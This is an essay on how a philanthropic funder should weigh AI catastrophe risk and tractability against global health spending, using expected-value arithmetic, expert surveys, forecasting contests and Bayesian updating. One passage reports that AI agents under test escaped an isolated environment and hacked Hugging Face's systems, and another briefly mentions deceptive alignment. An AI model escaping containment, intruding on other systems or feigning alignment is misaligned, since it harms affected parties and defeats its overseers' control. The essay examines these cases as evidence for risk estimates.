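# How the probability and tractability of AI catastrophe should change the share of giving devoted to long-termist causes

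## The decision and the calculation behind it

Long-termist giving is charitable spending that a donor judges by how much it improves the odds of a good long-run future. In practice it mostly pays for work on catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and failures of advanced artificial intelligence. Near-term giving is spending that a donor judges by the good it does people or animals within years or a few decades. The usual example is malaria prevention. A donor who does both has to choose a long-termist share, the fraction of the budget that goes to long-termist giving. The right share depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much donations can do to prevent one. Estimates of both keep changing, and it is not obvious how much the share should change in response.

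A hypothetical funder has $1 billion a year to divide between global health and AI safety, meaning research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing a disaster. Budgets of this size exist. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-year commitment of that amount to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Four months later, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a further $3.5 billion from the same grant-maker. If a safety technique the hypothetical funder had counted on fails, or AI systems become dangerous sooner than forecasters expected, should the funder move money from health to AI safety, or from AI safety to health because the AI problem now looks hopeless?

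The event at issue is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, take their version of this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and stress that it excludes any disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Under this definition, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000, even though he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%.

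AI safety is only one part of long-termist giving, so news about AI can change how money is divided among long-termist causes without changing their total share. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* compares causes by their cost per life saved among people now living, and gives rough figures of $375 for AI risk, $1,000 for biological risk and $4,500 for health programmes of the GiveWell kind. If AI work were a third as effective as the essay assumed, it would cost $1,125 per life, and on these figures the next dollar should go to preventing pandemics, not to bednets. However, the biological figure comes from the optimistic end of a range whose conservative estimate was about $104,000 per life. If the conservative estimate is right, the next dollar should still go to AI work, which at $1,125 per life would be four times as cost-effective as bednets.

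The funder has to compare causes by marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, rather than by the average good done per dollar. The two differ because of diminishing returns. The best projects get funded first, so each further dollar in a field tends to do less good than the one before. Reid concedes this for global health, where more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants. For catastrophe prevention, a commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guessed that donations on top of tens of billions of dollars would return 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. A funder who judged AI safety by its early successes could therefore be badly wrong about the value of the next grant.

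Large funders apply the idea of marginal value by setting a funding bar, the least good per dollar they will accept from a grant. If a funder holds two programmes to different bars, it can do more good with the same budget by moving money to the programme with the higher bar, and it should continue until the bars are equal. Coefficient Giving uses this argument to decide how much of its health money goes through GiveWell. The argument also applies to the choice between health and AI safety, if the funder is willing to measure both in the same unit.

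### The formula

The simplest common measure is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. A grant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving eight billion lives has an expected value of 800,000 lives, although it will almost certainly save none. For money spent against a catastrophe, the sum comes down to three factors:

*good per dollar = probability of catastrophe × relative reduction per dollar × value of what would be lost*

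The probability covers a stated period, such as this century. The relative reduction, called tractability here, is the fraction of that risk that an extra dollar removes. Defined this way, tractability already reflects how crowded the field is. The value of what would be lost can be measured in lives, life-years or something larger. If the unit is life-years, the formula gives life-years per dollar, and its inverse is the cost per life-year.

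The calculation multiplies probability by tractability because a grant's value depends on how many percentage points of risk it removes. Cutting a 5% risk by a fifth removes one percentage point, as does cutting a 50% risk by a fiftieth, so the two are equally valuable. Multiplying also gives a grant no value if there is no danger or if money cannot reduce it. Adding the factors would let a high enough probability make up for having nothing useful to fund.

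A high probability of catastrophe therefore isn't enough to justify giving more to AI safety. Suppose one funder puts the chance at 50% but believes that $1 billion would reduce it by only one ten-thousandth of its value, or half a basis point (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Another puts the chance at 2% but believes that the same money would reduce it by one hundredth of its value, or two basis points. The second funder should value AI safety grants four times as highly as the first, despite thinking catastrophe much less likely.

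Arguments for working on AI risk often omit an estimate of how much the work would reduce that risk. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* criticizes a popular argument for this omission, the claim that a 1% risk from AI is enough to justify working on it even for someone indifferent to future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses what people will pay for their own safety to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. That could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, but only if the spending reduces the risk enough.

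The cost per life saved also depends on whether an estimate of tractability is relative or absolute. The $375 figure for AI rests on an older estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. *Prioritizing x-risks* takes this to mean 1% of the existing risk, which it assumes is 10%. It also assumes 30 years of spending, so a total of $3 billion would save eight million expected lives. The paper acknowledges that the original wording was unclear. If 80,000 Hours meant one percentage point, the cost would be $37.50 per life, a tenth as much.

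The tractability term can also be negative. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem 2026) left this possibility out of a similar calculation, and readers objected. One of them, Michael Dickens, argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. An expected value calculation can formally include such harm. If a $1 billion programme has a three-in-four chance of removing 0.4% of the risk and a one-in-four chance of adding 0.4%, its expected reduction is 0.2%. It is less clear whether anyone can sensibly estimate the odds of the harmful case.

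### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and count only people now alive. The value of future generations, which could make the total far larger, is considered later.

Eight billion people have, on average, 40 years left to live, which makes 320 billion life-years. The risk that an AI catastrophe kills all of them is 5%. Spending $1 billion on AI safety removes 0.2% of that risk, so the absolute reduction is:

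*0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, or 1 basis point*

One basis point of eight billion lives is 800,000 expected lives, so $1 billion comes to $1,250 per expected life. At 40 years per life, that is 32 million expected life-years, or about $31 per life-year.

A suitable threshold for the funder is $100 per year of healthy life, which Coefficient Giving set for its global health grants in July 2026. The AI programme costs $31 per year of healthy life, less than a third of that.

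The more useful exercise is to run the calculation backwards and ask how low the probability could go before the programme failed. At $100 per life-year, $1 billion has to buy 10 million life-years. Removing 0.2% of the risk of losing 320 billion life-years yields 640 million life-years multiplied by the probability. Setting the two equal gives:

*break-even probability = 10 million ÷ 640 million ≈ 1.6%*

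The next dollar does more good in AI safety than in the health programmes only if the probability of AI catastrophe is above 1.6%. This threshold depends on the assumed tractability and on how much the health programmes cost per healthy year saved. If $1 billion removed only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 3.1%. It would also be 3.1% if the health programmes could save a healthy year for $50.

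A funder can state the break-even point as a price for reducing the risk, without splitting the factors. A reduction of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth 32 million life-years, so at $100 per life-year the funder should pay up to $3.2 billion for it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which collects such prices, records an answer of $3.5 billion from someone who also reasoned from the value of saving people now alive.

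The same review distinguishes the most a funder should pay from the lowest price available, which people often confuse. Above $3.2 billion per basis point of risk reduction, health programmes become the better buy. When choosing among AI safety grants, however, the funder should look for the lowest price per basis point. If good projects can achieve one for $300 million, paying $3 billion for it wastes most of the money, even though it is still a better buy than bednets.

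A catastrophe programme that governments ought to fund may still be too expensive for a philanthropist. Shulman and Thornley describe a $400 billion package for the United States, covering pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, which they expect to cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. The package passes an ordinary American cost-benefit test, because federal agencies value a statistical life at $7 million or more. Counting lives worldwide, and 40 years per life as in the running example, it costs about $2,000 per life-year. That is twenty times too expensive for a funder with a bar of $100 per life-year, although some cheaper parts of the package might meet that bar on their own.

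### How solid the inputs are

The figure of 40 years comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of about 73 and rounds the result. The method is crude, but the error is small by the standards of this subject. An earlier calculation used an average of 32.5 years, which would raise the cost from $31 to $38.

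Timing weakens the case more, because the example assumes the catastrophe happens now. If it came in 20 years, many people alive today would already have died and the rest would have fewer years to lose. The same reduction in risk would then save roughly half as many of their life-years, at a cost of about $60 each.

The 5% matches the median answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite. But the researchers were estimating the chance of either extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment, and people might live through the latter. If half of the 5% came from disempowerment that people survived, and the funder counted no loss in it, which is surely too harsh, the cost would double again, to about $125, and the programme would miss the bar. Two reasonable quibbles can therefore use up a margin of three, which is comfortable in most fields.

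The bar is also for healthy years, while the example counts all years of life. This is a minor problem. Lewis (2018) observes in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that a correction as large as a factor of two would imply that the average person lives with a disability as severe as major depression or blindness.

The 0.2% is the weakest number in the example, and nobody has measured it. Its main merit is that it implies a cost of exactly $1 billion per basis point, the high end of one published guess of $100 million to $1 billion in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. The review's own model of the AI safety research community produced a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, a nearly 700-fold difference, and it assumes that the community has done good on balance.

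Two other calculations show how much the answer depends on the inputs. Lewis also counted only living people, but he assumed a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over a century, or 0.01% a year, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. Per dollar, that is five times the proportional reduction in the running example, but the risk being reduced is 500 times smaller, so the $1 billion lowers it by only a hundredth of a basis point. Lewis's point estimates give a cost of about $4,000 per life-year, and when he used distributions for the inputs, the average cost was $9,200. He concluded that reducing extinction risk compared poorly with the best global health programmes, but well with health spending in rich countries.

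Clatterbuck (2024), in *Exploring Key Cases with the Portfolio Builder*, instead assumed that each $1 billion reduces the risk by three basis points, and counted everyone who will live in the next 120 years, about a trillion healthy life-years. That gives 300 healthy life-years per $1,000, or a little over $3 each. She chose these values to illustrate how a budgeting tool works and did not vet them. The difference between $3 and $9,200 comes entirely from the inputs. Part of the gap with Lewis is also bookkeeping, because his $1 billion buys protection for a single year. A funder has to make sure that the probability and the reduction cover the same period.

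### What happens when the news changes

If the funder doubles its estimate of the risk to 10% and changes nothing else, the same $1 billion buys two basis points of risk reduction, and the cost per life-year halves to about $16. If the estimate stays at 5% but the funder comes to think that the money removes only half as large a share of the risk, the cost doubles to about $63. Making both changes leaves the original cost per life-year unchanged.

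| Case | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Absolute reduction (basis points) | Expected life-years | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5% | 0.2% | 1 | 32 million | $31 |
| Risk doubles | 10% | 0.2% | 2 | 64 million | $16 |
| Tractability halves | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 16 million | $63 |
| Both | 10% | 0.1% | 1 | 32 million | $31 |
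| Break-even | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.31 | 10 million | $100 |
| Low starting estimate | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 6.4 million | $156 |
| Low estimate doubles | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 12.8 million | $78 |

The case in which probability and tractability both change deserves the most attention, because a single piece of news will often change both. If a leading safety technique fails, catastrophe becomes more likely and the next dollar spent on such techniques looks less useful. A funder who reacts only to the higher risk will move money that should have stayed where it was. Other news, such as evidence that powerful systems will arrive earlier than expected, can raise the risk without revealing much about whether safety research works, though an earlier arrival may leave the research less time to produce results.

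The last two rows show that the same news can change one funder's decision but not another's. A funder who starts with a 5% estimate of the risk is already well above the break-even probability, so doubling the estimate only confirms that its next dollar should go to AI safety. A funder who starts at 1% is below break-even, at $156 per life-year, and the same doubling makes the programme worth funding. A funder therefore needs to know how its estimate compares with the break-even probability before it can tell whether news about the risk should change its giving.

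An error in an input carries through to the result. Hazem based a calculation on a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its published figure was 25%, about 33 times higher. Hazem says his results scale in proportion to this probability, so the mistake made his case for safety work look weaker than it should have. An equal mistake in the other direction would have been just as easy to make and perhaps harder to notice.

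A funder who accepts this way of reckoning first estimates how probable an AI catastrophe is, how much of the risk money can remove, and how much future would be lost. Next, the funder converts value per dollar into a share of the budget, allowing for diminishing returns, since a field that is worth funding today may not be after another $500 million. The funder can then test the result against the doubts that a single calculation raises, starting with whether it holds up if future people count for nothing and whether anyone should stake large sums on such small changes in probability.

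## Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe and updating it

The worked example used a 5% chance of AI catastrophe. Published estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 50%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Which probability the funder needs

Many estimates assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work. The formula for good per dollar uses the unconditional risk, which is the risk given AGI multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the period, plus any risk from weaker systems. A funder who thinks AGI is 40% likely but enters a conditional risk of 15% into the formula overstates the risk from AGI by a factor of 2.5.

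Different evidence changes each of the two factors. An unexpectedly capable model is mainly evidence that AGI will come sooner. However strong that evidence is, it cannot raise the risk from AGI above the probability of catastrophe given that AGI is built. Evidence that developers can't control their systems raises that conditional probability.

Forecasters also define catastrophe differently. Some estimate only the chance of extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment, such as a lasting loss of control to AI systems. Another common estimate is the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, a loss from which the survivors could probably recover. The running example counts only the lives of people now alive, so the relevant probability is that of extinction. A funder who cares about the long-run future should also include the chance of permanent disempowerment.

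Finally, a forecast normally allows for the precautions the forecaster expects people to take, so a funder needs an estimate of the risk if it does not make the grant and everyone else acts as expected. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of an asteroid. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect it, the forecast risk would be about zero, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody need bother. The commenter thought this made probabilities useless for AI, because companies work on controlling their products anyway and no forecaster can define a world without precautions. A funder's estimate doesn't require such a world, because it leaves out only the funder's own grant.

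### The Future Fund's prize

One funder, the Future Fund, published the probabilities that would change its mind. The fund was a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, it planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. That September, Nick Beckstead announced prizes on the fund's behalf for work that changed its view of AI. He wrote that it was "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more, and that finding out would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

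| Proposition | Fund's position | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Anyone whose published analysis moved the fund to one of these thresholds would win $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either probability below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered smaller prizes for the best statement or critique of its position. It judged the entries itself, but a panel of outside forecasters could recommend a $200,000 award if they thought the fund had wrongly withheld a larger prize.

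The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he described them as betting odds he considered fair, not as the output of a statistical model. They covered only loss of control. The fund also listed the danger that a few people would use AI to seize lasting power, but did not estimate its probability. It rewarded only large changes to the probabilities because these would have clearer consequences for its work, though the announcement did not give the new budget for each threshold.

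The thresholds can be roughly applied to the running example. Beckstead sketched his forecast for the arrival of AGI as a curve about twice as high now as at the end of the century. Fitted to his 60% chance of AGI by 2100, that curve gives about a 41% chance by 2070, so his unconditional risk from AGI by that date was about 6%. The $500,000 thresholds correspond to unconditional risks of about 3% and 14%. All three figures are above the 1.6% at which the next dollar should move from AI safety to health. Only the $1.5 million threshold of 3%, which corresponds to an unconditional risk of 1.2%, would reverse the choice. The fund was mostly choosing among long-termist causes, so its own break-even points may have been quite different.

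Nobody collected a prize. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned on the 10th (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead added a note to the announcement that the fund was now very unlikely to pay any prizes.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor contest. It offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays on when AGI would arrive or on the risk of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and the rest to whether it clarified the concepts. The judges advised the same donors but came from both the long-termist and global health sides of the organisation. Before the contest, their estimates of the conditional risk ranged from about 5% to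 about 50%.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the winners chosen from 135 entries. Most of the winners argued that there is less reason to worry or more time. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for disputing the use of human evolution as evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly exceed its developers' ability to control it. David Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1%. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff derived starting probabilities from sets of comparable past events (reference classes). Schukraft warned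 that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that another panel might reasonably have picked other winners.

The remaining winner bears most directly on the funder's calculation. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates reached a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, which is also the break-even figure in the running example. He argued that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. Even if he is right, a funder who maximises expected value should still use the average. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, the figure for the formula is 15.5%. Bates's spread matters more for research, because a funder this uncertain should pay well to find out whether the risk is high or low.

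### Surveys and forecasting panels

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. The survey took place in October 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Random subsets received different wordings to test how much wording mattered. 1,321 respondents gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

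The wording of the questions affected estimates of risk, but it affected estimates of dates much more. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome from one particular cause, human inability to control AI systems. That event is part of the wider one and cannot be more probable, yet 51% of this group gave it a chance of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the wider event. The difference is small and the groups were made up of different people, but it suggests that respondents were not working from a careful model. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance to machines being able to automate every occupation until 2116.

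Estimates of risk have also been slow to follow AI progress. The median estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming human-level AI is built, was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean estimate of that chance fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

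In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) to try to persuade one another over several months, but they mostly failed. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap was similar for extinction from any cause, at 6% against 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

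The Forecasting Research Institute then picked 22 people with strongly opposing views on AI risk and had them discuss their disagreements. It reported that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters on both sides of the debate agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective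 rules before one this large could happen.

| Who answered | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of people by 2100 | 2% |
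| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of people by 2100 | 10% |

A funder can also use the panel's answers to update its estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose it treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities and considers rapid progress 25% likely. Its estimate should be 4%. If a run of strong new models convinces it that rapid progress is 50% likely, the estimate rises to 6%. Doubling the probability of rapid progress raises the overall risk by only half, even though the risk is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress.

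The same holds for the date of AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 75% chance that they will agree by 2065. Together, these imply about a 60% chance by 2065, under a definition of AGI that excludes physical work. Multiplying this by Beckstead's 15% risk conditional on AGI would give an unconditional risk of 9%, compared with 6% using his own AGI timeline.

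### Whether good forecasters are better guides to risk

If either the experts or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had forecast AI much better than the other group, a funder could side with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

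That favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. A funder who had trusted the two groups equally would have put the chance of extinction at 1.7%, the average of their medians. Weighting the experts 2.5 to 1 would raise that estimate to a little over 2.2%. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would count the same surprise four times, since in each case AI improved faster than people expected.

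Even the small update may be too large. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to their beliefs about extinction. A forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve could still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

More recent forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate, though they tend to be too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skill. In spring 2026, the median forecast from the expert panel was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

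### Choosing a starting figure

A funder with no strong view could average the experts' estimates, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. The two camps in the institute's 22-person study gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The simple average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%. The simple average is right if one camp is broadly correct and the funder cannot tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both camps are making noisy guesses at the same quantity. The camps still disagreed about how the world works after long discussion, so the simple average seems closer to the truth here, though it lets one alarmed group dominate the result.

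Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The question was nearly the same as the one Grace and colleagues asked. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample, and a funder whose acquaintances mostly work on AI safety hears from a similarly skewed group.

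A funder can't get an independent opinion from AI either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers. Kauk thinks the models' agreement probably reflects their training data, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A funder that treated the models' answers as evidence in addition to the survey would be counting the survey twice.

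A reasonable starting estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment is 5%, which matches the researchers' median and is near the 6% implied by Beckstead's figures. An estimate near 2% is easier to defend for extinction alone, and is barely above the 1.6% break-even probability. A funder who counts only people now alive is therefore close to indifferent between AI safety and health, and new evidence could easily change which one they favor.

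### How far evidence should move the estimate

The standard rule for revising a probability is Bayes' theorem. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a funder puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, or five in 100 equally likely worlds. A warning sign that would appear in 60% of the worlds with a catastrophe and 20% of those without one has a likelihood ratio of 3. It would appear in three of the five catastrophe worlds and 19 of the other 95. A funder who sees the sign is in one of those 22 worlds, so the funder's estimate should rise to 3 in 22, or 13.6%.

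| Starting probability | Starting odds | Odds after the evidence | New probability | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% | 2.7 |
| 15% | 3 to 17 | 9 to 17 | 35% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 1.5 |

The same evidence almost triples the estimated risk for someone who began at 1%, but raises it by only half for someone who began at 50%. The second person's estimate rises by 25 percentage points and the first person's by only about two. But if tractability is fixed, the value of a grant rises by the same factor as the estimated risk, so the person who began at 1% has more reason to reconsider.

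The Future Fund's prizes also correspond to likelihood ratios. Going from 15% to 35% takes a ratio of about 3, so the fund was offering $500,000 for an argument as strong as the warning sign above. Going down to 7% takes a ratio of 2.3 in the other direction. The $1.5 million prizes required a likelihood ratio of about 6 to get below 3% and 17 to get above 75%.

The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. In the example, 78 of the 100 worlds show no sign, and two of those end in catastrophe, so a funder who looks for the sign and doesn't find it should lower the estimate from 5% to 2.6%. Someone who raises the estimate after every alarming story but never lowers it after a year without one will end up with an estimate that is too high.

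### Why observers disagree about the same incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commentators agreed on these facts but drew very different lessons from them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the break-in as documented evidence of the kind of pattern that warns of a loss of control over AI. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejected the idea that the AI had gone rogue and blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, concluded that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict the agents properly.

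People who disagree about how much such a break-in should change the estimate are disagreeing about the likelihood ratio. Someone who blames a badly built test environment would expect the break-in about as often whether or not AI turns out well, so the ratio is near 1 and the estimate should hardly move. Someone who thinks the agents' behaviour is a product of current training would expect more of it in the dangerous worlds, and might choose a ratio of 3. They therefore disagree about how often well-controlled AI systems would do this in a badly built environment, which researchers can test.

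Someone already worried about AI catastrophe may also have good reason not to change their estimate after an incident. Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, saw the hack as both foreseeable and a sign of a blind spot in AI policy. Anyone who was nearly certain that something like it would happen has already included it in their estimate. An incident could also make the world safer if it frightens governments into adopting useful rules.

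After an event, a consistent forecaster's probability of catastrophe cannot exceed their old probability divided by the probability they gave the event. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, gets this wrong in an otherwise useful example. Two people see an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. One had given the attack an 80% chance and raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 10.2%, which is possible. The other had given it a 1% chance and goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, but the attack can raise this person's estimate at most 100-fold, to one in 10,000. To go further, they have to admit that their original view of AI was mistaken and start again from a different one. That is often the sensible response to a big surprise, but it is not an ordinary update, and its size can't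 be calculated from a likelihood ratio.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by deriving it from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes. They find no such events or theory for extinction through AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100.

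They also doubt that a track record could help. A forecaster who is otherwise perfect but never goes below 1% will badly overstate every rare danger. Yet by their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule. The logarithmic rule also sets no limit on the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to guess high. They suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of this incentive and partly because people who fear AI are more likely to work on its dangers.

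Part of this argument does not apply to private funders. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on legitimacy, since a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can accept. They say that forecasts may help private decision makers. A foundation that gives away its own money does not restrict anyone's freedom, but their objection that forecasts are unreliable still applies, because the foundation could waste its money by relying on a bad one.

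The usual reply is that nobody can avoid estimating the risk. One side of the exchange in *Probabilities Without Measurements* doubts that people can decide on any basis other than their own degrees of belief, and gives the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella. If the hypothetical funder accepts the tractability and values in the running example but still gives its next dollar to health, it is acting as though the risk were below 1.6%, even if it calls the risk unknowable.

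Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They might answer that judging roughly whether a policy raises or lowers risk takes less evidence than estimating a percentage. That is fair, and it also limits what the reply can achieve. Given the other inputs, a budget shows only which side of a threshold the funder's probability is on. It does not show the precise probability or give any reason to think the funder's belief is a good one.

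Funders have good reason to ignore small changes in estimates this unreliable. When capable forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, a funder should not rearrange its grants because a survey median has risen from 5% to 6%. Beckstead's thresholds, which required evidence strong enough to halve the estimate or more than double it, seem about right.

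## Estimating how much of the risk money can remove

The running example assumed that $1 billion removes 0.2% of the risk of AI catastrophe. Nobody can check such a figure against results, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether safety work prevented one or none was coming. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates randomized trials, the standard evidence in global health, as impossible here because researchers would need several copies of the world. Funders therefore have to rely on guesses, and the methods differ mainly in which quantity people guess.

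### Comparing the risk with and without the work

The most direct method is to ask someone how likely a catastrophe is with a given body of work and how likely it would be without it, then take the difference as the absolute reduction in risk. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) is a discussion among effective altruists about what a basis point of risk is worth. One participant said they would be at least twice as worried about AI if the existential-risk research community and everything it had produced vanished. For someone who now puts the risk at 5%, that means the community has already removed at least five percentage points, or 500 basis points.

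The participant put the community at about 100 people. Even if each had cost $150,000 a year for a decade, the total would be $150 million, which implies more than 3,000 basis points per $1 billion, compared with the one basis point per $1 billion assumed in the running example. Early work may well have been unusually valuable, but it is also easy to say "twice as worried" without meaning it as a precise estimate. The participant also wondered how many of these researchers would have done the work without the funding. If many would have, the effect of the money could be much smaller.

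Another weakness of the method is that nobody can intuitively tell a 5% risk from a 4.99% risk, so people can only judge programmes far larger than a single grant. The funder then has to scale their estimates down to the size of the grant.

### Dividing a whole field's effect by its cost

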